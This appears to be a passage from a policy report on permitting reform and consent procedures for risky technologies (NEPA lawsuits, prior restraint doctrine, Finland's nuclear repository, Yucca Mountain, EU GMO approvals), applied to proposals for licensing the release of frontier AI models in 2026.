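The Stanford study that Catanzaro cites, by Michael Bennon and Devon Wilson, covered 355 large projects whose impact statements agencies finished between 2010 and 2018. Objectors sued over 28 percent of all the projects and nearly two-thirds of the solar projects. A 2025 study by the research group Resources for the Future, which Joule Post summarises, also covered only projects that needed a full impact statement. It found lawsuits against nearly a third of the solar projects and half of the wind projects.

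*Dispelling the Myths of Permitting Reform and Identifying Effective Pathways Forward* (Adelman, Engels and colleagues, 2025) instead counts all large wind and solar projects. Between 2010 and 2021, objectors brought federal environmental suits against about 3 percent of the wind projects and less than 1 percent of the solar projects. Most of these projects stood on private land and needed no federal review, so there was usually no federal decision to challenge. Adelman and colleagues also cite John Ruple and Kayla Race, who found that objectors sued over only about one in 450 NEPA decisions of all kinds.

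| Study | What it counted | Share with a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ruple and Race | All NEPA decisions | About 0.2% |
| Adelman and colleagues | All large wind and solar projects | About 3% of wind, under 1% of solar |
| Resources for the Future | Wind and solar projects with a full impact statement | Half of wind, nearly a third of solar |
| Bennon and Wilson | Large transport and energy projects with a full impact statement | 28% |

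The low and high figures can both be right. Suppose agencies make 10,000 decisions and 1 percent, or 100, need a full impact statement. If objectors sue over 28 of those 100 and none of the others, they have challenged 28 percent of the decisions that needed a full statement, but only about one in 357 of all decisions.

The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favours permitting reform, reviewed 387 NEPA cases that federal appeals courts decided between 2013 and 2022. Agencies won about 80 percent of all the cases and 71 percent of those about energy. Agencies may win because the threat of a suit made them prepare carefully, rather than because most suits lack merit, as reformers conclude. The figures could also overstate how often agencies win, because they leave out cases that ended in a lower court, where an agency that loses may redo its review instead of appealing.

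The Breakthrough Institute also put the average delay for energy projects at 3.9 years. Adelman and colleagues object that the study covered only appeals, which are the longest cases, and did not check whether a court had stopped work. A four-year lawsuit may cause little or no delay if the builder keeps working during it. But banks may refuse to lend until the case ends, so a project can stop without a court order.

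Resources for the Future found that projects that faced a suit took 53 months to start operating, compared with 38 months for the rest. The lawsuits don't account for all of that 15-month gap, since people tend to sue over projects that are already in trouble with neighbours, local governments or engineers.

Adelman and colleagues conclude that litigation is rarely the main cause of delay, and blame staffing and management for much of it. In 2012, the federal office in Anchorage took an average of 37 days to process an oil or gas drilling permit, while the one in Buffalo, Wyoming, took more than 300 days under the same law. They also cite a survey in which developers blamed environmental regulation for delaying or ending less than 15 percent of their wind and solar projects. Opponents can go to local governments and state courts, so closing the federal courts to them would not end the opposition.

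Their case is convincing for wind and solar power as a whole but weaker for large projects on federal land. It also largely leaves out the effects of fear of lawsuits. Officials may add a year of studies to a review that nobody ever challenges, and a developer may abandon a site on a lawyer's advice, but a count of lawsuits includes neither. None of these studies measures the main benefit that reformers promise, which is the time saved if officials were less afraid of losing in court.

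### Suits by objectors and suits by applicants

Nearly all these limits apply to objectors who challenge an approval. Applicants also sue, either because an authority refused permission or because it has not decided, and American reformers generally want to make it easier for them to do so. The version of BAAJA that Bookbinder analysed in October let applicants enforce an agency's deadlines in court. It also set unusual penalties for missed deadlines. Senior career officials responsible for a late review would have had to spend at least half of each working week fixing the problem, and the head of the agency could not have travelled more than 25 miles on official business until the review was finished. The U.S. Senate's *Substitute Amendment to Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act* (2026) kept a section on avoiding unreasonable delays in permitting.

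The FREEDOM Act, a bipartisan bill from February 2026, also combines enforceable deadlines with court remedies and protection for projects that already have most of their approvals, according to *Federal Permitting Reform in the 119th Congress*.

If a refusal or delay can put officials before a judge within months, while an unlawful approval will at worst mean rewriting a report, they have a reason to approve doubtful cases. There is still a fair argument for treating applicants and objectors differently. An applicant who gets no answer has no decision to challenge and may be losing money every day, while an objector has already had a chance to comment.

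This imbalance could be larger for AI even without new limits on lawsuits. Federal courts hear only plaintiffs who have suffered, or are about to suffer, a concrete injury of their own. Someone who lives beside a planned wind farm can usually show one. But if a person sues because a model might help terrorists build a weapon, a court may well decide that the harm is too speculative, or too general because everyone faces the same risk. A company that cannot release its model can easily show an injury and has plenty of money for lawyers.

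Current AI proposals give courts a role. The FRONTIER Act includes a court-review clause, and Anthropic has put forward court enforcement as an option. But a general right to sue would mostly serve developers. To have approvals checked too, lawmakers might need an independent appeal board, or a public advocate with access to the test results and the power to ask the board for a second decision.

### Is a licence to release a model a limit on free speech?

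American AI developers may also have a constitutional argument that wind-farm companies lack. Under the First Amendment, courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which are government orders or licensing rules that block speech before anyone hears it.

The leading case on licensing is *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required cinemas to submit every film to a board of censors. Ronald Freedman, who ran a cinema in Baltimore, was convicted of showing a film without submitting it, although the state agreed that the board would have approved it. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the procedure made it too easy for the board to suppress a film by delay. The Court required three safeguards. The censor must approve the film or go to court within a short, fixed time. In court, the censor must prove that the law does not protect the film. The court must decide promptly.

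If the same rules applied to AI, an authority would have a limited time to either approve a model's release or ask a judge to block it, and it would have to prove its case. That time could be very short. In a 1971 case about imported obscene pictures, the Supreme Court gave customs officials 14 days to start court proceedings and the courts 60 days to finish them. Testing a frontier model thoroughly could take longer than 14 days.

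The burden of proof would be an even bigger problem. Under *Freedman*, an AI authority would have to make the case against a product, as EPA had to under the old chemicals law, and the company would not have to show that the product was safe.

Whether *Freedman* applies depends first on whether releasing a model counts as speech. Mark and Scher (2025) write in *Governing AI R&D* that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model, because engineers write them and use them to exchange ideas. They think it probably also protects text that a person produces with a model's help, but probably not the model's weights, which are trillions of numbers that instruct a machine and that no human can read as a message.

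People who want stronger protection reply that a language model's function is to produce language, so the machine cannot be separated from its speech. They also point out that the First Amendment protects listeners, who can have a right to receive even foreign propaganda. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues instead that AI outputs are not protected speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a case about a teenager's death, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech.

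The closest precedent for software concerns encryption. In the 1990s the mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed an export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint on source code, the human-readable form of a program, partly because it lacked the *Freedman* safeguards. The full court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, the government relaxed the export rules, and the Supreme Court never considered the case. The ruling is therefore not binding, but a developer's lawyers would cite it.

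Even if releasing a model is speech, the *Freedman* safeguards might not apply to a law that regulates something other than the content of that speech. In 2002 the Supreme Court held that Chicago could require permits for large events in its parks without those safeguards, because the city was managing the use of the parks regardless of what speakers wanted to say. An AI authority would argue that it was similarly regulating what a model can do, such as breaking into computers. Courts have often accepted similar arguments about software.

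But the authority would test a language model largely by reading its answers, and some tests would concern particular subjects. Mark and Scher think that rules against giving out instructions for biological weapons may well count as restrictions on content. The government would then have to show that it had a compelling reason and had restricted no more speech than necessary. They think this would be difficult but possible. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups, and it did not require proof that any particular attack was coming.

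In a 1990 case about licences for sexually oriented businesses in Dallas, three justices took a middle position on the burden of proof. They thought a short deadline and prompt court review were essential, but that the city did not have to bring the lawsuit or carry the burden of proof. They reasoned that a business that needs a licence to operate has a strong incentive to sue, while a cinema owner may give up on a single film. That reasoning fits AI companies well. If courts followed it, the authority could still require a developer to show that its model was safe, as long as the authority decided quickly.

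The speech argument also probably gets weaker the earlier the authority steps in. Publishing weights at least resembles publishing a document, but training a model or using it inside a company communicates little to the public. A licence for those stages would be easier to defend, though outsiders also know least about the model then.

Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to assume that courts will give AI models strong protection. Lawmakers who did so would write clear criteria, a firm deadline and fast court review into the law from the start. These provisions would be useful even if *Freedman* did not apply, but they protect only the applicant. If Congress combined them with BAAJA's limits on objectors, a developer could get a refusal before a judge within weeks. Someone who proved that an approval was unlawful would get a corrected report, but the model would already be public.

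## How have public votes on risky technologies been kept from deadlock?

A court can order a late official to decide and can cancel an unlawful decision. It can do much less when a town council or a parliament votes no, since elected bodies may refuse a project simply because they don't want it. Some consent procedures for risky technologies depend on such votes. A deadline cannot make a community agree, and asking for its consent would be pointless if silence counted as agreement.

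Finland and the United States both gave elected bodies a say over where to bury nuclear waste, and the European Union gave its member governments a vote on genetically modified crops. Finland's repository is nearly ready to open. The United States spent billions of dollars and has no repository, and European governments have repeatedly voted on crops without reaching a decision.

### Finland asked the town first

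Spent reactor fuel stays dangerous for many thousands of years. Finland plans to seal it in iron-and-copper canisters and leave them in tunnels 400 to 450 metres deep in bedrock (Xinhua, *Finnish regulator backs operating license for world's 1st spent nuclear fuel repository*, 2026). In 1983 the government set a target of choosing a site by the end of 2000, and the Nuclear Energy Act of 1987 specified who had to agree and in what order.

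| Step | Who decided | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent of the host municipality | Eurajoki council | 24 January 2000 | 20 votes to 7 in favour |
| Decision in principle | Government | 21 December 2000 | Approved |
| Ratification | Parliament | 18 May 2001 | 159 votes to 3 in favour |
| Construction licence | Government | November 2015 | Granted |
| Operating licence | Government | October 2026 | Granted |

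The central step is the decision in principle, a government ruling that a project is in line with "the overall good of society". The act, as published on Finlex, Finland's public database of laws, sets two conditions for this ruling. The host municipality must have stated its support for the project, and nothing must have emerged to suggest that the facility could not be made safe. The government may weigh the benefits and drawbacks only once both conditions are met.

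Neither the government nor parliament can override the municipality's veto, and a municipality's silence does not count as support. Kojo (2008), in *Compensation as Means for Local Acceptance*, contrasts this with Sweden, where municipalities also have a veto but people doubted it would hold in a conflict with the national government.

Posiva, a waste company owned by Finland's two nuclear operators, applied in May 1999 to build a nuclear waste repository at Olkiluoto, an island in Eurajoki that already had a nuclear power plant. The ministry handling the application invited comments from more than 20 organisations, including other ministries, neighbouring towns, trade unions and a conservation group. None of these could block the project. The nuclear safety regulator, STUK, gave a preliminary opinion that a safe repository looked possible, which is much easier to judge than whether a finished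 one is safe.

Opponents challenged the council's vote in court. The Supreme Administrative Court rejected their final appeal in November 2000, which ended this dispute before the government made its decision. The government decided ten days before the target date it had set 17 years earlier.

Parliament could uphold or reverse the decision but not amend it, so members could not add conditions that would have sent the project back to Eurajoki or the government. Parliament upheld the decision by 159 votes to three, and Nuclear Engineering International's *Finland approves world's first waste site* reports that 37 members were absent and one abstained. Until parliament had decided, the act also barred the company from taking steps so expensive that they might limit parliament's freedom to reverse the decision.

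### What the early yes covered

The Finnish Government's *The decision in principle by the Government on 21 December 2000* (2001) allowed Posiva to dig underground research tunnels and study the rock in detail, but not to build the repository. Posiva needed a construction licence to build it, and later a separate operating licence. If the government refused the construction licence, the decision would give Posiva no right to compensation. The decision would expire if Posiva did not apply for a construction licence within 15 years.

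The permission also limited the quantity of fuel. Posiva had asked for room for up to 9,000 tonnes, some of it from reactors not yet approved. The government allowed about 4,000 tonnes, enough for the existing reactors. Parliament added 2,500 tonnes in 2002, when it approved a fifth reactor. In 2010 it approved a further extension for a planned sixth reactor by 159 votes to 35, according to Finland Abroad's *Parliament approves construction of two new nuclear power plant units*, but that reactor was never built. Finland therefore asked for political consent once for each defined amount of waste, and a larger project needed a new vote.

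Asking early separated the political decision from the safety review, two questions that are often mixed up. The council and parliament decided whether Finland should bury its waste at Olkiluoto if experts could show that it was safe. STUK then had about 25 years to determine whether it was. By 2026, the regulator and its outside experts had spent more than 250 person-years on the project. If the municipality had kept its veto until the end, Posiva would have had to work and spend money throughout the review without knowing whether the town would accept the result.

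The safety review still ran late. Posiva applied for the operating licence in December 2021 and hoped to start in March 2024. The ministry asked STUK for its opinion by the end of 2023, then extended the deadline in stages to June 2026, and STUK published its favourable assessment that August. The delays did not reopen the question of consent, and the earlier votes did not lead to waste being buried before STUK had finished its review.

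The government granted the operating licence in October 2026, 22 years after work began on the site (eNCA, *Finland grants licence for world's first nuclear waste repository*, 2026). The licence covers 6,500 tonnes of spent fuel, the total approved in the first two political decisions. No other country has licensed the operation of a spent fuel repository. But Posiva cannot bury any fuel until it finishes commissioning tests and STUK carries out a final inspection, and the company has given no starting date (World Nuclear News, *Posiva given go-ahead to operate Finnish used fuel repository*, 2026). Once the repository is fully running, Posiva expects to bury up to 60 canisters a year until the 2120s.

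### Why Eurajoki agreed

The order of the votes only partly explains why Eurajoki said yes. Until 1994, an official municipal report contained a sentence forbidding the disposal of nuclear waste in the town. The council voted to keep that sentence in 1993 and to delete it a year later. Between those votes, parliament banned both exports and imports of nuclear waste, so Finland had to deal with its own spent fuel and Eurajoki did not have to fear receiving waste from other countries.

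Refusing the repository would not have made Eurajoki free of nuclear waste. Much of Finland's spent fuel was already in pools at Olkiluoto, within the municipality, and might have stayed there. Alternatively, another municipality might have taken the repository and its tax revenue, since four municipalities, including Eurajoki, were still candidates in the late 1990s.

Eurajoki also depended heavily on the nuclear operator TVO, Posiva's main shareholder, which had supplied about a third of the municipality's tax revenue in the 1980s. Kojo reconstructed the bargaining from the minutes of a working party of local politicians and company managers, which researchers could see only after a court ruling in 2006. The group met 21 times in the two years before the council's vote. Posiva agreed to lend the municipality €6.9 million for a new home for the elderly and to rent the mansion that housed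 the existing one. The rent repaid the loan.

Some of Kojo's findings make the municipality's consent look less free. TVO had appealed against its property tax bills, and shortly before the vote the municipality faced repaying €1.19 million. It demanded that TVO agree, before the council met, to make up the loss. The municipality also mentioned increased safety risks from the repository in a draft request for higher property taxes, but removed the passage after the companies objected. A few leading politicians conducted most of these negotiations. Finnish municipalities had no state funding to commission their own studies, whereas Sweden used a national waste fund to pay for its candidate municipalities' information work.

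Kojo concludes that accounts of Finland's smooth procedure usually give too little weight to compensation and economic dependence. Jalonen (2014), in a presentation on the repository, emphasises that local people were used to nuclear plants, benefited from them and trusted them. These explanations are compatible, since the veto gave Eurajoki something to bargain with, and people who already lived beside reactors were more willing than most to bargain over a repository.

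Sweden's experience is some evidence that Finland's result was not a fluke. The council of Östhammar, another municipality with a nuclear plant, voted 38 to 7 for a repository in October 2020, and the Swedish government approved it in January 2022. The waste company had applied in 2011, so the council's formal vote came much later in the process than Eurajoki's.

Finland is now changing the procedure that worked. The government's 2026 bill for a new Nuclear Energy Act would make the decision in principle more general and send it to parliament only as a report (World Nuclear News, *Finland looks to reform nuclear energy legislation*). Under an earlier draft, parliament would no longer vote on these decisions (Helsinki Times, *Government to decide on nuclear projects under new law*). That draft also tied the municipality's support to the construction licence. Kuntaliitto (2025), the association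 of Finnish municipalities, wanted that support to be required at the decision in principle as well if the company already had a site in mind. During the parliamentary debate, a member proposed keeping the municipal and safety checks at the early stage (Eduskunta, *Punkt i protokollet PR 64/2026 rd*, 2026).

Parliament has since passed a new act, whose text is in the Eduskunta's *Eduskunnan vastaus EV 110/2026 vp* (2026). The government intended it to take effect in January 2027. Holding the town's vote later would let a company start planning sooner, but the company would have more to lose if the town refused.

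### Nevada's veto and its override

The United States began with a procedure that looked fairly similar. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act of 1982 required the Department of Energy to compare several sites for a waste repository and recommend one to the president. The host state could formally object, and its objection would stand unless both houses of Congress voted to override it. Congress also planned a second repository, so that one region would not have to take all the waste.

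In 1987, however, Congress ended the comparison early by dropping sites in Texas and Washington State and telling the department to study only Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert. Nevada has never had a nuclear power plant. Eurajoki had competed for its repository and could withdraw, whereas Nevada was chosen by other states' representatives, and people there called the law the "Screw Nevada bill".

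President George W. Bush recommended the site to Congress on 15 February 2002. Governor Kenny Guinn sent Nevada's formal objection on 8 April. The act limited debate, barred amendments and gave Congress 90 days of session to respond, so opponents could not use the Senate's usual methods of delay. The House voted 306 to 117 to override the objection on 8 May. On 9 July the Senate voted 60 to 39 to take up the override and then approved it by voice vote. Bush signed the resolution two weeks later.

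This procedure worked well as a way to force a decision. Nevada had a clear chance to object, and Congress answered openly and within the time allowed, with recorded votes on the main questions. But the override only selected the site. The Department of Energy still needed a construction licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, money from Congress every year, and land and water in Nevada.

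Nevada could fight at each of these points. Its state engineer had already refused the project permanent water rights in 2000. The state also sued over the radiation standard, and in 2004 a federal appeals court threw out the standard's 10,000-year time limit. The Environmental Protection Agency later extended the period to a million years. When the department applied for its licence in June 2008, almost six years after the override, Nevada filed more than 200 objections.

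The commission's three-year deadline ran out in June 2011, as ACOEL, an association of environmental lawyers, notes. By then the politics had changed. Harry Reid, a Nevada senator who had opposed the project for decades, had led the Senate majority since 2007. While campaigning in Nevada, a closely contested state, Barack Obama had promised to stop the project, and in March 2010 his administration had asked to withdraw the licence application.

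A panel of the commission's own judges ruled that the department could not withdraw the application, because Congress had ordered the review. The commissioners then split evenly on whether to overturn that ruling. The review stopped anyway. Gregory Jaczko, the commission's chairman and a former aide to Reid, had told the staff to end it in October 2010, according to a judge's opinion quoted in Power Magazine. Congress also stopped providing new money.

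### A court order without a repository

South Carolina and Washington State, which held waste that was supposed to go to Nevada, asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, to make the commission continue. Washington was one of the states whose own site Congress had dropped in 1987. The judges waited a year for Congress to settle the funding question, but it did not. In August 2013 they ordered the commission to resume, by two votes to one (*In re Aiken County*).

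The commission still had at least $11.1 million for the review, according to midpage's case summary *In Re: Aiken County* (2013). Judge Brett Kavanaugh reasoned that an agency with a legal duty and some money to carry it out could not stop merely because it disagreed with the policy. "Congress sets the policy, not the Commission," he wrote, as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The D.C. Circuit Goes Nuclear*. Judge Merrick Garland dissented because the money was far too little to finish the review, and he thought the commission would spend it all on unpacking its boxes and packing them up again.

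The order achieved more than Garland expected but less than the states wanted. The commission's staff completed their safety evaluation in January 2015. They found that the design met most of the technical requirements, but they did not recommend a licence, partly because the department still lacked rights to the land and water. Nevada was thus still withholding water more than twelve years after its veto was overridden. The hearings on Nevada's objections, which would have cost several hundred million dollars more, never resumed.

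During his first term, President Trump asked Congress for money to restart the process, did not get it, and dropped the request in 2020. The United States still had no permanent plan for nuclear waste in October 2026 (Zaremba, 2026, *World's First Permanent Nuclear Waste Site Wins License in Finland*).

Reformers could conclude that Congress gave Nevada too little power, which gave the state reason to resist rather than negotiate. They could also conclude the opposite, that Congress left Nevada too much power and should also have overridden its control of water and guaranteed the funding. The Mountain Valley Pipeline shows that Congress can remove most remaining obstacles if it wants to, but that pipeline was nearly finished, and the majority in Congress had to hold for only a few days. A repository needs money and political support for decades, and in that time a state determined to stop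 it may elect a powerful senator or help choose a president.

A federal advisory panel, the Blue Ribbon Commission on America's Nuclear Future, recommended in 2012 that the government look for communities willing to host nuclear waste. That would bring the United States closer to Finland's approach, though a willing town would still need its state to agree.

### European votes that decided nothing

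The European Union reversed the usual default for genetically modified crops. If member governments cannot agree on a crop, the decision passes to the European Commission, the EU's executive.

A company must first submit safety data, and the European Food Safety Authority gives a scientific opinion. The Commission then drafts a decision, and representatives of the member states vote on it. Approving or blocking the draft requires a qualified majority, currently at least 55 percent of the countries with at least 65 percent of the EU's population. If countries with 45 percent of the population vote yes, countries with 40 percent vote no and the rest abstain, neither side has a qualified majority.

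The draft then goes to a second vote. Ministers in the Council used to hold this vote, but since 2011 an appeal committee of national representatives has usually done so. If that vote also produces no qualified majority, the Commission has to decide. The old rules required it to adopt its own proposal. The rules since 2011 provide only that it "may" adopt the proposal, but the Commission maintains that the laws on genetically modified products still oblige it to reach a decision within a reasonable time.

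Lawmakers had reason to want a way out of deadlock. From 1998 to 2004 the EU approved no new genetically modified crops or foods. This was not because anyone had formally banned them, but because several governments had announced they would block them until stricter labelling rules were in place. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, whose panel found in 2006 that the EU had caused undue delay.

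The default has since worked fairly reliably for imports. Governments repeatedly failed to reach a majority for or against approval, and the Commission approved dozens of products for food and animal feed. In April 2015 it approved 17 in one day, ten of them new and seven renewals. European livestock farmers depend heavily on imported soya, much of it genetically modified, so refusing approval or delaying it too long would have been expensive.

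Growing the crops in Europe was far more contentious, and the Commission often avoided using its power in those cases. It did approve a potato called Amflora for cultivation in 2010. Hungary sued, and in 2013 the EU's General Court cancelled the approval because the Commission had not given member states a vote on its revised drafts. The manufacturer, BASF, had already withdrawn the potato from the European market.

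### Maize 1507

The longest dispute concerned maize 1507, a variety that produces a toxin against certain insects. Pioneer, an American seed company, and a partner applied in 2001 for permission to sell it for cultivation. The food safety authority gave a favourable opinion in January 2005, but the Commission did not put a draft to a vote, and Pioneer sued the Commission in 2007 for failing to act. The Commission held a vote in February 2009, which produced no qualified majority. It then failed to send the proposal to ministers, so Pioneer sued again.

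In September 2013 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law by not taking that next step, but did not order it to approve the maize. The Commission sent its proposal to ministers in November, and in January 2014 the European Parliament passed a nonbinding resolution against it by 385 votes to 201.

When ministers discussed the proposal that February, 19 governments opposed it, five supported it and four abstained. Under the vote weights then in force, the opponents had 210 of 352 votes, about 60 percent, but needed 260 to reject it. The four abstaining countries, including Germany, had 65 votes. If Germany and any two of the others had voted no, ministers would have rejected the maize. Instead, the decision returned to the Commission.

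The health commissioner, Tonio Borg, had told ministers that the Commission would be legally obliged to approve the maize's cultivation, but it did not. The Commission put the maize to another round of votes in 2017, again without a qualified majority, and still did not authorise cultivation. A rule that requires an institution to decide is therefore weaker than one that grants permission automatically, because the institution can still delay and an applicant who wins in court may get only another vote.

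### Who took the blame

The default also changed how governments voted. A minister could oppose a crop at home, or abstain, knowing that the Commission would probably have to deal with the consequences. If the Commission approved the crop, critics could say unelected officials in Brussels had overruled most of Europe, and if it delayed, seed companies and exporting countries blamed it for ignoring the science. Few voters knew that their government had abstained, because the official record of these committee votes did not normally show how each country had voted.

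In 2016, when governments had similarly failed to decide on the weedkiller glyphosate, Commission president Jean-Claude Juncker complained that it was wrong to leave the Commission with a decision that the countries would not make. In 2017 the Commission proposed to ignore abstentions in the appeal committee, publish each country's vote and refer some deadlocks back to ministers. Ignoring abstentions would have made it easier to reach a majority, and publishing votes would have shown voters which governments were avoiding the decision. The proposal stalled, unsurprisingly, since it needed the support of governments that benefited from the existing rules.

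A 2015 EU law, Directive 2015/412, changed the rules for cultivation by letting each country keep a genetically modified crop out of its own fields even if the EU considers the crop safe. While an application is pending, a government can ask the company to exclude its territory. If the company does not object within 30 days, its silence counts as consent and the exclusion takes effect. If the company objects, the government can still ban cultivation on grounds such as land use, farm policy or economic effects, as long as the ban does not contradict the EU's assessment of environmental risk.

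By the first deadline in October 2015, 17 countries had asked to exclude their whole territory. Belgium asked on behalf of Wallonia, and the United Kingdom on behalf of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. The companies did not object. Governments that opposed the crops could prevent their cultivation at home, while farmers in Spain and Portugal could keep growing the one modified maize already on the market.

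The law did much less to settle EU-wide decisions. The 2017 vote on maize 1507 came after the exclusions, and some governments still opposed a crop that nobody could grow in their countries. Perhaps they objected to approving it anywhere, or did not want to explain a yes vote at home. The Commission had also proposed letting countries restrict the use of imported modified food and feed, but the European Parliament rejected this by 577 votes to 75 in October 2015. Imports are much harder for a country to control than what its farmers grow, and many members thought the proposal would be unworkable in a market where food crosses borders freely.

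### Who may refuse, when and how often

| | Finland | Yucca Mountain | EU modified crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may refuse | The municipality, the government or parliament; later, the safety regulator can block operation | Nevada, unless Congress overrides it; later, the licensing commission | Member states acting together; since 2015, each country for its own fields |
| When | Before full investigation of the site and construction | After years of study at one site | After a safety opinion on each crop |
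| How often | The municipality and parliament once for each defined amount of waste | Nevada once formally, then through lawsuits, water rights and annual budgets | For every product, and again at renewal |
| If nobody decides | The project stays forbidden | Nevada's objection stands; a late licence stays undecided | The Commission must decide, but can delay |

Finland avoided deadlock without approving anything by default. Its strictest veto applied at the start, when a refusal would have cost relatively little and Posiva could have turned to another town. The United States let Nevada object only when no other candidate sites remained, and then overrode the objection. Europe asked the same governments to vote on one product after another, so opponents who lost one vote soon had another.

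Three cases cannot show how much of this comes from the procedure, because Finland also has fewer than six million people, a tradition of trusting its regulators, and suitable rock beneath a town that already had reactors. But the comparison suggests that lawmakers should consider what a refusal would leave in place. Refusal meant leaving spent fuel in pools beside the people voting in Finland, keeping other states' waste out of Nevada, and leaving most European farmers with the seeds they already used.

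If AI followed the Finnish sequence, a legislature would first vote on a defined class of systems, with an upper limit on capability or computing power. A technical authority would then review each model within that limit, and a developer that wanted to exceed it would need another vote. The first vote would have to come before developers had spent so much that refusal no longer seemed possible. To avoid that problem, Finland restricted spending until parliament had decided. Whether a legislature's vote on AI would express the public's consent to superintelligence is a separate question.

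The municipal veto is harder to copy. A repository has one host, which can negotiate for jobs, taxes and a new retirement home in return for accepting most of the local risk. An AI model can affect people everywhere once a company releases it. A town could reasonably refuse a data centre because of its noise or electricity demand, but it would have no special claim to accept the model's other dangers on everyone else's behalf. If every affected country had a veto, the procedure would soon have more veto points than Europe's. An opt-out like the one for maize would work only if a country could keep the model's effects outside its borders.

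## Which of these devices are already in rules and bills for advanced AI?

No federal statute requires an American developer to get permission before releasing a frontier model. But in the summer of 2026, OpenAI limited the launch of a model until the government cleared it, and by December members of Congress had made three serious proposals for a legal power to stop dangerous models. Deadlines, default approval, single authorities and limits on lawsuits all appear in these rules and proposals. Some time limits restrict how long officials can keep a model off the market but don't require them to examine it by a set date.

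### Release control without a statute

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. The order limits the time for a review and disclaims any licensing requirement, so on paper a developer can legally decline a review or release its model if no answer comes in time. For months the administration had dismissed concerns about AI and national security and concentrated on overriding state AI safety laws. That changed after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented cyber capabilities, in April 2026, according to Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026).

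The launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was less relaxed. OpenAI told the government beforehand about its plans and the model's capabilities, and the government asked it to start with a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI agreed and told officials who was taking part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had planned an open launch and called the change bad news. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that this formalised a practice of government approval for public releases. It also doubts that OpenAI agreed freely, because the company had noticed how the government was behaving.

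The government also put legally binding export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Such controls require a licence before an item goes to the countries or people they cover. They can apply well beyond foreign customers, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the country as an export.

Ordinary export licensing already contains several of the reformers' devices. A 1995 executive order requires the Commerce Department to decide on an application or send it to the president within 90 days. Other departments have 30 days to give a recommendation, and any that miss the deadline are treated as having no objection. If departments disagree, the dispute goes up through a series of committees and can end with the president. Congress has also exempted these decisions from the usual form of judicial review. However, an applicant has no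 licence until one is granted, even if a deadline passes.

Critics call the combination of requests and controls licensing without published rules or deadlines. An FDA applicant knows what evidence it must submit and when to expect an answer, but critics say a developer in OpenAI's position knows neither. When a company agrees to a government request, people who think its model is too dangerous to release also have no formal decision to challenge in court.

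The administration responds that participation is voluntary and the order creates no licence. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House was sceptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. An informal arrangement has advantages for both sides, because officials can adapt the review to each model and a company can telephone the people who will give it an answer. But participation is less voluntary when the same government can restrict a company's exports.

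By December the White House was asking more of frontier developers. Its SI Force gave them until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026). Their paper, *The strongest AI bills yet*, also describes approval before release as, in effect, the administration's current approach, although an order six months earlier had disclaimed licensing.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

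OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for federal regulation would require developers to submit frontier models to CAISI, the Commerce Department body that evaluates AI models, but CAISI could not block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without the evaluation.

This resembles default approval, but much less depends on the deadline. Unlike the Environmental Protection Agency under the old chemicals law, CAISI could not have refused anyway, so it would lose only the chance to report first. That report could still matter a great deal in a later lawsuit. If CAISI had warned a developer that its model could help someone attack a power grid, and the developer released it regardless, the warning would be strong evidence, which a late evaluation could not provide.

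The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the requirement binds only as far as CAISI can carry it out. If five developers each released four frontier models a year and one team needed a month to evaluate each model, CAISI would need 20 team-months a year, or nearly two teams working without a break. It would need more in practice because competitors often release models close together. With a single team, about eight of the 20 models would be released unevaluated.

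The blueprint would rely on private assessors, an industry that barely exists. The institute suggests that with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent. It regards liability for severe harm as the hardest part of the blueprint to define. OpenAI proposed a single principle, that there should be no blanket protection from such liability, and left others to work out a workable legal standard. In a system where the evaluator cannot stop a release, that standard would be the main deterrent to a reckless one.

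Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, also from June, set out several options for a power to block models. In one, the government could enforce the rules only through the courts, so a developer could release a model while the judge considered the case. In another, officials could issue provisional orders that stop a release at once but lapse unless they survive review. A few weeks either way may be tolerable for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but if the developer is about to publish the model's weights, a court order could come too late to stop them spreading.

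In October a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress leaked to Politico. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and developers could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours of finishing its assessment.

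Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) calls the draft much weaker than the leading House bill and argues that it could make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. That is plausible, because no statute currently sets a minimum number of deaths that officials must foresee before asking a company to wait. An Anthropic spokesperson defended the draft as a set of sensible policies that the company had advocated since June.

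### From a court's decision to the secretary's

That House bill began as a discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released it on 4 June, two days after Trump's executive order. It would have made developers of the most powerful models hire government-licensed private verifiers. If a verifier found a model too dangerous to release, a state or federal attorney general could have asked a court to block it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*.

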